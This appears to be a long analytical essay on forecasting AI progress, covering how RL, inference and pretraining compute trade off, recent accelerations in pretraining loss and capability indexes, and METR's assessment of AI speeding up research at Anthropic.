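| RL compute, relative to pretraining | Total training compute | Increase over the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

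The same sixth of a jump requires 9% more compute near the top of the table and 820% more at the bottom. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that the model's RL compute had already matched its pretraining compute, which would put Grok 4 in the middle row.

Ord estimated in November 2025 that developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold, enough for one jump, while at most doubling their total training compute. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by about a million. He calculated that for Grok 4 this would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips in xAI's data center with five new data centers of the same size, and using five years' worth of the world's electricity to run them. He thought that 10 or 100 times more RL might still bring a noticeable improvement or two in reasoning, but that RL scaling would no longer be cheap after that.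 At his rate of one jump per millionfold increase, a 100-fold increase is worth a third of a jump.

Counting operations also understates how much chip time RL takes. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 15% to 35% of their top speed during pretraining but only 5% to 20% during RL. At the midpoints of those ranges, an operation takes twice as much chip time in RL as in pretraining.

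### Is a millionfold too pessimistic?

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord draws a strong conclusion from very little data. He read the slopes off a few points on charts from which OpenAI had removed the compute figures. (A later version of the o1 charts, which Ord includes in his paper, does confirm that both cover a 100-fold range.)

The slope also depends on the algorithm. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to compare ways to do RL, and combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL. Epoch AI points out that accuracy rises more than twice as steeply with ScaleRL as with GRPO, a common alternative. If better algorithms also doubled the slope for frontier models, an OOM of RL would improve performance as much as an OOM of inference. One jump would then take 1,000 times more RL instead of a million times more.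 But the experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so this is only an indication of how much the rate could change.

Ord had a theoretical reason to expect RL to scale badly. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) summarizes his earlier calculation that a model learns 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour from RL than from pretraining. A model gets feedback on every word it predicts in pretraining, but in RL it may write thousands of words and then learn only whether the final answer was right.

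A commenter on *How well does RL scale*, the LessWrong version of Ord's essay, found a flaw in this explanation. If RL always needed 10,000 times more compute than pretraining for the same result, said the commenter, whom Ord addresses as Jacob, its curve would start later but rise just as fast, and 100 times more RL would still bring as much improvement as 100 times more pretraining. RL scales worse only if the model learns less from each unit of compute as training continues.

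Training steps take more compute as answers get longer. Ord notes that during the training of DeepSeek's R1, responses grew steadily from about 500 tokens (short pieces of text, often whole words) to about 9,000. If answers keep getting longer at a steady rate, 100 times more compute allows only ten times more training steps. Jacob still expected RL to need just 1.5 to 2 times as many OOMs as pretraining, rather than three times as many. One jump would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL. Ord agreed that his theory didn't fully explain the slope, but he kept his estimate because he had taken it from the charts.

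There may be no fixed rate at all. Khatri and colleagues find that RL gains follow an S-curve:

*gain in score = (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)*

*R₀* is the score before RL, *A* is the highest score that RL can reach with this recipe, and *C* is the RL compute. *M* is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. If *B* is 1, a developer who uses a tenth of *M* gets 9% of the possible gain. Successive tenfold increases in compute raise that to 50%, 91% and 99%. The first two increases each add 41% of the possible gain, but the last adds only 8%, so a rate measured in the middle of the curve overestimates the gains near the top.

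Developers can raise the ceiling by changing the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, the estimated ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. Larger models had higher ceilings too. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports something similar about one setting, the number of attempts a model makes at each problem during RL. The best number of attempts rises with compute, but only up to a point that depends on the model, the training data and the difficulty of the problems.

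Later models show that RL can keep improving a model even when it takes a lot of compute. Cursor used more compute on post-training Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the base model, and the model's coding ability kept improving on Cursor's own internal benchmark, mostly on hard problems. This doesn't refute Ord's rate, which counts a 20-fold increase in RL compute as about a fifth of a jump.

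The best ECI score rose by 24 points in the 15 months after GPT-5, or about one more jump. But it is hard to tell how much of that came from RL. Developers rarely publish their RL compute, and the rapid fall in pretraining loss during 2026 casts doubt on Ord's premise that pretraining had stalled.

### One release, counted four ways

A hypothetical release might use 10 times the pretraining compute of its predecessor, 1,000 times the RL compute and 30 times the inference compute. These are increases of 1, 3 and about 1.5 orders of magnitude. At Ord's rates, each increase is worth half a jump, so the release counts as one and a half jumps.

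| What the forecaster counts | Pretraining | RL | Inference | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining only | 0.5 | | | 0.5 |
| RL only as a way to make longer reasoning useful | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Everything, at Ord's rates | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Everything, at Jacob's rate for RL | 0.5 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.5 | 1.7 to 2.0 |

At 2.8 years per jump, the same release is worth anything from 1.4 to 5.6 years of progress.

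The second row is there because RL and longer reasoning overlap. Ord argues that most of the benefit of RL comes from teaching models to use long chains of reasoning productively. If that were all RL did, the extra RL and extra inference in this release would produce a single improvement, and adding their gains would count it twice.

### Other ways to count a gain twice

Gains from hardware and algorithms can also overlap. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), imagines a company that uses 60% of its chips' capacity. It buys more chips but has trouble connecting them, and usage drops to 40%. Its engineers then bring usage back to 60%. The company could call this a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms, but a forecaster who counted the new chips at the usual 60% has already included that gain.

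The overlap can be larger with tools. If one technique gives a model a calculator and another lets it run its own programs, both mostly fix the same arithmetic mistakes, and a model with both may be hardly better at arithmetic than a model with one. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a single technique applied after pretraining usually improves a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Four such techniques at 10 times each would add up to two jumps, but that total is too high if their gains overlap.

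### Methods that make each other stronger

Adding can also give too low a total. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to study how pretraining and RL interact, because small models can learn it with little compute and a computer can check every move. They pretrained models of different sizes on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used RL on chess puzzles. They tried 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

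More pretraining helped in two ways. Models with a lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of RL, and models that had seen more games also improved faster with each tenfold increase in RL. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a language model on mathematical text. Rush reports that at Cursor, too, a lower pretraining loss led to better results after RL.

Suppose, for example, that each OOM of RL adds 5 points to a lightly pretrained model's score and 8 points to a heavily pretrained one's. Heavier pretraining alone adds 10 points, and three OOMs of RL on the lightly pretrained model add 15. A forecaster who measures these gains separately and adds them expects 25 points from doing both. The actual gain is 34, because the three OOMs of RL add 24 points to the heavily pretrained model.

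The best mixture also changes with the budget. For Shen and colleagues' 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of compute in the best runs rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. So an exchange rate from one model may be wrong for a model that has already had much more of one method than the other.

Some methods hardly work until models are large. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, a way to save memory. It seemed to have little benefit when researchers tested it on small models in 2019, but it became important as models grew. Ho thinks that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of effort.

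Josephson and colleagues measured gains by pretraining loss and found that three techniques together were worth 3.5 times more compute in a small model. That figure can't reliably be multiplied by the factor of 10 that Ho and Berg found for reasoning, because theirs comes from benchmark scores. A change that improves loss by a given amount may not improve benchmark scores by a corresponding amount.

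### Gains that can't happen again

Some of the recent gains a forecaster uses to estimate the interval between jumps may be one-offs. RL could grow a millionfold for at most twice the total cost only because it started from almost nothing. Byrnes similarly points out that engineering improvements have limits, because a company can't use more than 100% of its chips' capacity or store a number in less than one bit.

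Users' willingness to pay limits inference scaling. In the LessWrong discussion, Ord notes that many people spend less than a dollar a day on an AI subscription. A jump through inference alone would multiply the compute behind each answer by 1,000 and, at current prices, raise that spending to nearly $1,000 a day. Ord thinks most consumers might accept a tenfold increase. The other two orders of magnitude would have to come from cheaper computing, which would take four years at his figure of half an order of magnitude a year.

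Other commenters thought he was underestimating demand, because a model that can finish longer tasks is worth more to its users. Epoch AI adds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. A score of about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, cost about a third as much in December 2025 as it had eight months earlier. If costs kept falling tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it might cost $500 two years later. The limit on inference is therefore more of a delay than a permanent barrier, although Epoch AI warns that small, cheap models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

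New one-off gains may also replace the old ones. Byrnes quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who says that leading AI companies regularly find improvements worth a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. Ten improvements of 1.2 times multiply to a factor of about six, even though each can happen only once. A forecaster who extrapolates the total assumes that such discoveries will continue at the same rate, which is different from assuming that one method will scale forever.

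### Abilities with no equivalent

The compute-equivalent gain is undefined when no amount of compute would let the old method match the new one. Suppose the curve for ordinary models levels off at 90% on some benchmark and a reasoning model scores 95%. The third step of Ho and Berg's procedure fails because the curve never reaches 95%. The gain can stop meaning much in practice long before the curve levels off. Ho and Berg warn that a very large gain could correspond to a "purely fictional" training run, since there isn't enough text in the world to carry it out.

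Tools and new kinds of input are the clearest examples of gains that more pretraining can't replace. A model without internet access can't report this morning's share prices, and a model that accepts only text can't describe a photo. Byrnes puts tools, image input and reasoning in a category of progress that isn't really about efficiency.

It is less clear whether gains from RL can be added to the same count. One commenter asked Ord whether the pretrained version of Grok 4 could match the finished model if it had 100 times more inference, as the exchange rate implies. Ord replied that RL also makes more inference useful, so the two don't simply replace each other. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that inference is often the more efficient way to improve on tasks a model can already do. But it says RL has also enabled models to do tasks, including many of METR's, that they couldn't have done before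 with any amount of inference.

The chess experiments support both views to some extent. If RL only makes a model more reliable, the model before RL should often find the right answer when given several tries. Shen and colleagues compared success on one attempt with success on at least one of 16. RL steadily improved single-attempt success, but in all except the smallest models it did little for success within 16 attempts, and sometimes made it slightly worse. Much of the gain was therefore in reliability, which extra attempts could partly replace if there were a way to identify the correct one.

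On the hardest puzzles, though, RL sometimes moved a correct move into the model's top three choices when the model had previously given it a probability below 5%. In other cases, RL strengthened the model's preference for a wrong move. A single exchange rate combines gains in reliability with new abilities, and the chess results suggest that the mix of the two depends on how hard the task is.

### Is a rough total still useful?

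Leaving methods out can be a bigger mistake than adding them badly. If we count only training compute, GPT-5 is a tenth to half a jump beyond GPT-4, but on benchmarks it was about a full jump ahead.

Ord's rates come closer. He puts the growth in RL up to o3 at 10,000 times, and his reading of GPT-5 implies another factor of ten. Those five orders of magnitude count as 0.8 jumps, and the increase in training compute brings the total to between 0.9 and 1.3. Adding a 30-fold increase in inference would raise it to between 1.4 and 1.8. That is too high, which suggests that the rate for RL already includes much of the benefit of longer reasoning.

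The match could still be luck. GPT-4 had almost no RL of this kind, so the growth in RL since then can be any number, depending on where the chart starts. The total also leaves out improvements in pretraining algorithms.

Another option is to measure all training improvements together, which requires no exchange rates. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, an AI safety research institute, examines the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, compared with about 3 in earlier work that looked only at pretraining. But a model that reasons for longer also scores higher for its training compute, so part of this progress only shifts costs from the developer's training budget to users' bills.

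Ho, who describes many of these problems himself, thinks rough estimates of progress are worth having when several different approaches support the same conclusion. For the invented release, that means reporting one to two jumps. The range is wide, but for work like mathematics and coding it excludes the half jump that pretraining alone would give. For writing fiction, where reasoning has helped little, half a jump may be about right.

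## Do jumps keep arriving at the same pace?

A forecaster who multiplies the remaining jumps by a past interval assumes that the next jump will take as long as the last one. Each 100-fold increase in compute costs far more than the one before, which is a reason to expect longer intervals. But measured by the ECI, the latest jump took only about half as long as the previous one.

### The cost of the next jump

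Training runs grow much faster than chips get cheaper. Alexander's rule of thumb in early 2024 was that each GPT costs about 30 times more than the one before. If each one also uses 100 times more compute, a dollar must buy about 3.3 times more compute with each generation.

Grok 4's training run is a convenient starting point because Epoch AI has estimated its size (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) and cost ($500 million). The table adds two jumps to it, first at Grok 4's prices and then by Alexander's rule.

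| Jumps beyond Grok 4 | Training compute | Cost at Grok 4's prices | Cost by Alexander's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | $50 billion | $15 billion |
| 2 | 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP | $5 trillion | $450 billion |

OpenAI's 2025 budget for research compute was about $9 billion, which had to cover experiments as well as final training runs. One jump beyond Grok 4 would cost roughly two to six times that. A second jump would cost almost half a trillion dollars even by the lower estimate. Aschenbrenner thought developers could not spend much more than a trillion dollars on a cluster, and a cluster usually costs several times more than any single training run on it.

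The time to the next jump in compute therefore depends on how fast spending grows. Epoch AI estimates that compute grows fivefold a year, and at that rate a 100-fold increase takes 2.9 years. If a dollar buys 3.3 times as much compute after each such interval, better hardware increases compute only about 1.5-fold a year, and the rest has to come from higher spending.

| Yearly growth in spending on the largest run | Yearly growth in its compute | Years per 100-fold jump |
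| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.3-fold | 5-fold | 2.9 |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 4.1 |
| none | 1.5-fold | 11 |

These intervals apply only to raw compute. Better algorithms and RL can still improve models after spending levels off, and so far rising costs have not visibly slowed how fast models improve.

### Ability sped up in 2024

Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Among models that don't reason before answering, the best score rose by 6 points a year. A jump of 24 to 26 points takes a little over four years at the slower pace and less than two at the faster one.

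| From | To | ECI gain | Time | Points per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | GPT-4 | about 26 (estimate) | 2.8 years | 9 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-5 | 24 | 2.4 years | 10 |
| GPT-5 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 24 | 15 months | 19 |

The first two intervals are similar in length, but the second combines a slow period with a fast one. The best score rose by only 4 points in the 15 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by 20 points in the 14 months before GPT-5. GPT-4's unusually large lead exaggerates the contrast, since other models first had to catch up. Still, a forecaster who looked only at the length of the intervals would have missed the change in pace.

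Estimates of the acceleration's size vary. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI finds that growth in the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024 and growth in time horizons by 40% in October 2024. *METR Time Horizons* describes a larger acceleration in time horizons, which double every three and a half months in recent models instead of every seven. Horizons grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Another 36-fold increase would take three years at the old rate, about 2.2 years with a 40% acceleration, and one and a half years if horizons double every three and a half months.

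Progress on one benchmark, WeirdML V2, shows no acceleration. Epoch AI found that a single straight line best fits the whole period on this set of unusual machine-learning problems. Models have only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent RL at such restricted conditions, which would explain why progress there hasn't sped up.

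### A sharper bend in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss changed later and more abruptly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's measurements and argued that developers should track loss as a shared measure of progress.

Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the log-perplexity on OpenAI's chart is this loss calculated with natural logarithms, so the figures are not in bits.

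overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last column below converts them into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gives to the correct next token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that produced groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
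| Next range of interest to OpenAI | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" in that last range. It also thinks AI could conceivably bring a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, as soon as 2027.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5, leaving out an internal model. The loss falls by 0.022 a year on the first line and by 0.156 a year on the second, which begins in February 2026 and is about seven times steeper.

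Going from 0.76 to 0.69 means lowering the loss by 0.07:

- at the old pace, 0.07 / 0.022 = 3.2 years
- at the new pace, 0.07 / 0.156 = 0.45 years, or between five and six months

The new pace is based on less than a year of data. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speedup ranges from four to ten times, depending on the fit. If we keep the old pace fixed, the estimate of five or six months becomes a range of four to nine and a half months.

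These dates are for reaching a level of loss, though, and equal drops in loss don't necessarily bring equal gains in ability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

The steps also differ mathematically. Some text is unpredictable even to a perfect model, so the loss has a floor above zero. The floor for OpenAI's code is unknown, but if it were 0.5, going from 0.99 to 0.92 would remove 14% of the avoidable loss, while going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 27%. The second step would be the larger achievement and would probably take much more effective compute.

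### How much of the bend is real?

The old pace of 0.022 a year is an average over a very uneven history. Don't Worry About the Vase, a blog by Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, except for GPT-4.5, which scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did in 2026. OpenAI then went back to smaller models, whose loss was higher. If it had kept building on GPT-4.5, the line before 2026 would be steeper and the bend would look gentler.

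A change in tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may have hidden some earlier progress. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer, and OpenAI introduced another with GPT-4o. Suppose a model's total loss over a passage is 27. If the old tokenizer splits the passage into 30 tokens, the average loss per token is 0.9. If the new one splits it into 27 longer tokens, the average is 1.0, although the model predicts the passage equally well. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart doesn't correct for this. If so, the apparent lack of progress after GPT-4 is partly an artefact of the new tokenizer. But a switch in 2024 can't explain a steep fall that began in 2026.

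Ord suspects that the chart's shape comes from how OpenAI measures loss. One of his objections is that OpenAI tests its models on code and has been training recent ones more heavily on it. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence against this objection. He measured the loss of open-weight models, which anyone can download, on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, using only text written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of results were strongly correlated. OpenAI's models could still be different, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

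Anthropic's data also show faster progress, but the change is less pronounced than OpenAI's. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss has fallen faster in 2026 too. The change is smaller than OpenAI's partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies use different test data, so their losses can't be compared directly.

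### Why didn't the ability indexes bend as well?

If lower loss makes a model more capable, a sevenfold acceleration in loss should show up in measures of ability. METR sees no matching acceleration in early 2026 in either the ECI or the METR Capability Index (MCI), which Kinniment and colleagues used in their November update.

Techkoll summarizes a research note from 5 December in which Kinniment and two colleagues proposed an explanation. They think models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason for longer or check their work. Improving at this can raise benchmark scores while the loss stays almost the same. Both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly, so the scores reflect the combined effect of loss and token use.

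Suppose the ECI rises by 14 points every year. In both 2024 and 2025, better use of output might have supplied 11 of those points and lower loss only 3. In 2026, better use of output might have supplied 4 and lower loss 10. The loss would then have started falling much faster, even though the index kept rising at the same rate.

This example also shows a weakness in the explanation, which works only if progress in using output slowed at about the time progress in loss sped up. That could happen if a company moved researchers and compute from RL back to pretraining, but it may also be too convenient. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, and its notes get less review than its reports. One test would be to limit how many tokens models can use. If the hypothesis is right, scores under such limits should have risen faster in 2026.

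It may also be too early to see the bend. Claude Fable 5 scored 162 on the ECI in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, a rate of about 28 points a year. Each score is uncertain by around three points, so five months is too short to tell whether the pace has changed. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by a LessWrong user who has replotted METR's data, suggests that indexes built from benchmarks may also be biased toward straight lines, because people design new tests in response to what models can do.

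OpenAI's models provide better evidence that the loss leaves out a large part of progress. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, their loss barely changed, but their ECI rose by 27 points, more than a full jump. A forecaster who counted jumps by loss would have missed this gain.

Ivanov estimated the missing part for 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI from its release date and the loss of its base model (the model before later training). Among models with the same loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight score rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of the progress (35% to 75%) came from something other than lower loss. If pretraining stopped improving and the rest of the progress continued, a jump would take about three and a half years instead of a little under two.

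OpenAI's figures roughly fit this. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the loss fell by 0.08 and the ECI rose by 13 points. At that rate, the further fall in loss to 0.76 would add 24 points, half of the 48-point gap between GPT-4 and the best models of November 2026. The calculation assumes that equal drops in loss mean equal gains in ability, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

Kaplan and Pachocki disagree about how much weight to give the loss. Pachocki believes that intelligence comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text, and that most other methods make use of intelligence the model already has. He proposed that each developer adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not pass a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan agrees that developers need shared limits and calls loss an excellent research tool, because it can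 forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But large-scale RL brought big gains on the ECI with almost no change in loss, so he thinks a limit based only on loss would miss much of what makes models capable.

Kaplan's objection matters more to a forecaster when RL is advancing quickly, as it was in 2024 and 2025. Pachocki's measure is more informative when pretraining has sped up, as it seems to have now.

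### Two years of pretraining work at once

One explanation for the bend in OpenAI's loss is that the company was catching up after a delay. The LessWrong user gw points out in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. METR's lines bend at almost exactly that time.

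On gw's account, OpenAI first solved its problems with large pretraining runs, then applied two years of ordinary improvements by human researchers, along with compute it had acquired but not yet used for a bigger run. Spud and GPT-6.2 were five or six months apart, enough time for another large run, which outsiders estimate takes three to four months. gw isn't certain that this happened, but considers it the default explanation and thinks METR should have included it.

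If gw is right, neither of METR's slopes is a good guide to the future. The flat slope is too slow because OpenAI was stuck, and the steep one is too fast because it includes the backlog. Averaging over both periods avoids this. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to a loss of 0.76 in about November 2026, the loss fell by 0.15 in 3.7 years, or 0.041 a year. At that rate the next 0.07 takes 1.7 years, compared with 3.2 years on the flat slope and less than half a year on the steep one.

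Anthropic's curve is a small problem for this explanation. Its loss kept falling before 2026, so Anthropic had less of a backlog, yet its progress also seems to have sped up. The speedup is mild enough that larger training runs alone might account for it.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

A backlog in OpenAI's pretraining can't explain why Anthropic's benchmark scores also began to rise faster in late 2025. METR investigated the speedup at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

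METR concludes that Anthropic has probably been improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The public evidence comes mostly from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which also covers unreleased models:

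| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
| --- | --- |
| METR's main estimate from the AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways to analyze the same question | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

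METR guesses that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times what it was, AI assistance alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times its earlier level (80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72). METR also rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause, in a passage that dprkay quotes.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

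Anthropic's numbers were close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the company's public and private statements from August. In public, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two.

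### Or did RL arrive later at Anthropic?

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread still active in November 2026, nostalgebraist objects that OpenAI sped up in a very similar way in 2024, when agents were too weak to have caused it. Most people attribute that speedup to reasoning models and RL. Anthropic didn't speed up then, but it did in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. To nostalgebraist, it looks like both companies got the same one-off benefit from large-scale RL at different times. Progress in the world's best models has not sped up fourfold, as it might have if two separate causes had each doubled the pace.

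Epoch AI's public scores fit this pattern:

| Company | Models compared | Period | ECI points per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | o1-mini to GPT-5 | September 2024 to August 2025 | 15 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | August 2025 to September 2026 | 15 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | February 2024 to September 2025 | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 | September 2025 to June 2026 | 22 |

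OpenAI's pace did not change between the two periods, even though its researchers were using agents heavily by 2026. If agents had doubled the pace of research everywhere, OpenAI's scores should have risen faster too. The table is not conclusive, because errors of a few points at each end could change Anthropic's later rate by about six points a year. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 in November, so OpenAI may have sped up since September.

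RL can't explain everything either, because the loss on OpenAI's chart is the base model's, before RL. A late start with RL at one company therefore doesn't explain faster progress at both. A sceptic needs at least two causes: RL for Anthropic's benchmark scores and delayed pretraining work for OpenAI's loss. Faster research with AI could account for both, but the timing fits poorly. dprkay expects a fairly long delay between a new model becoming available and its effects on later models, since researchers have to learn to use it and the next training run takes time. METR itself thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

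The explanations can all be partly true. For example, agents might have helped OpenAI's engineers clear their backlog sooner, in which case both explanations would account for part of the loss.

### One-off gains and lasting ones

A forecaster needs to know whether the recent gains came from a single step forward or a permanently faster pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks the scores of unreleased models rule out the view that Anthropic made one step forward with Mythos, a line of larger models, and otherwise kept its old pace. He says one could argue for that view from released models alone. dprkay found that a step at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the AECI quite well.

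Suppose the target is two jumps away, or 48 ECI points, the old pace was 15 points a year, and the step is worth 8 points.

| What happened | Points left | Points per year | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 48 | 15 | 3.2 years |
| One step forward, old pace afterwards | 40 | 15 | 2.7 years |
| One step forward, then 1.63 times the old pace | 40 | 24 | 1.6 years |
| No step, twice the old pace | 48 | 30 | 1.6 years |

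The disagreement between dprkay and METR doesn't affect this forecast, because both believe the pace has increased. A one-time jump with no change in pace would move the forecast date only half a year earlier.

The pace could also keep increasing. If better AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, each jump takes less time than the last. At a constant 1.6 years per jump, three jumps take 4.8 years. If the speed of research doubles after each jump, they take 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4 years, for a total of 2.8 years.

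In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra says she thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires progress to be twice its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious about timing, and finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July. Cotra now works at METR but had no part in its investigation.

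Compounding requires the other inputs to research to keep up. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion. dprkay lists several inputs that can't keep doubling. RL may already use too much of training compute for its share to double again, and companies can't train new expert researchers quickly. By mid-August 2026, roughly the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by AI use were each using at least $7,500 worth of tokens a day, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. dprkay thinks this spending could double only a few more times before becoming unsustainable, even if the tokens cost OpenAI only a tenth of that price.

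## How have forecasts based on jumps turned out?

A forecast based on jumps can go wrong if the inputs grow more slowly than expected, if abilities don't improve in step with the inputs, or if better abilities don't let AI do more kinds of work. Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast has held up well on inputs and abilities. It looks weaker on the kinds of work AI can do, though it has a year left to run. Other forecasters who reasoned from successive GPT models have since changed their dates, some to earlier ones and some to later ones.

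### Did Aschenbrenner's inputs grow?

In June 2025, a year after the essays came out, a user of the forum LessWrong checked the essays' numbers against public data. For compute, the user drew a line starting at GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP) and rising by half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year. xAI's Grok 3 was 0.4 OOMs above the line. Claude Opus 4 was 0.24 OOMs below it, by a speculative estimate, and Meta's unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth was 0.76 OOMs below.

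By December 2026 the line has reached about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest run with a known estimate, Grok 4's, is a third of that, but it is 17 months old. If the largest runs have grown fivefold a year since then, they are now about three times the line's value. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) repeats a rumour that Anthropic's Mythos has about five times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as the company's previous largest models. Compute has therefore probably kept up with the forecast, but outsiders can't confirm this.

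For algorithms, the auditor multiplied the efficiency gains from three sources: better optimizers (the procedures that adjust a model during training), designs that use only part of the model for each word, and better data. Cautious estimates give 1.5 × 2 × 1.2 = 3.6 times, and optimistic ones 2 × 3 × 1.8 = 10.8 times. The auditor spread these gains over 15 months and got 0.4 to 0.8 OOMs a year, a range that includes Aschenbrenner's 0.5. But GPT-4 was 27 months old by then, and over 27 months the same gains come to 0.25 to 0.46 OOMs a year, below his prediction. One commenter warned that new optimizers often seem to offer large gains but are rarely used in big training runs.

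Later evidence fits Aschenbrenner's forecast better. Epoch AI's best guess from February 2026 is 1 OOM a year, with a range of 0.3 to 1.7. That figure includes gains from later training, some of which he counted separately as "unhobbling."

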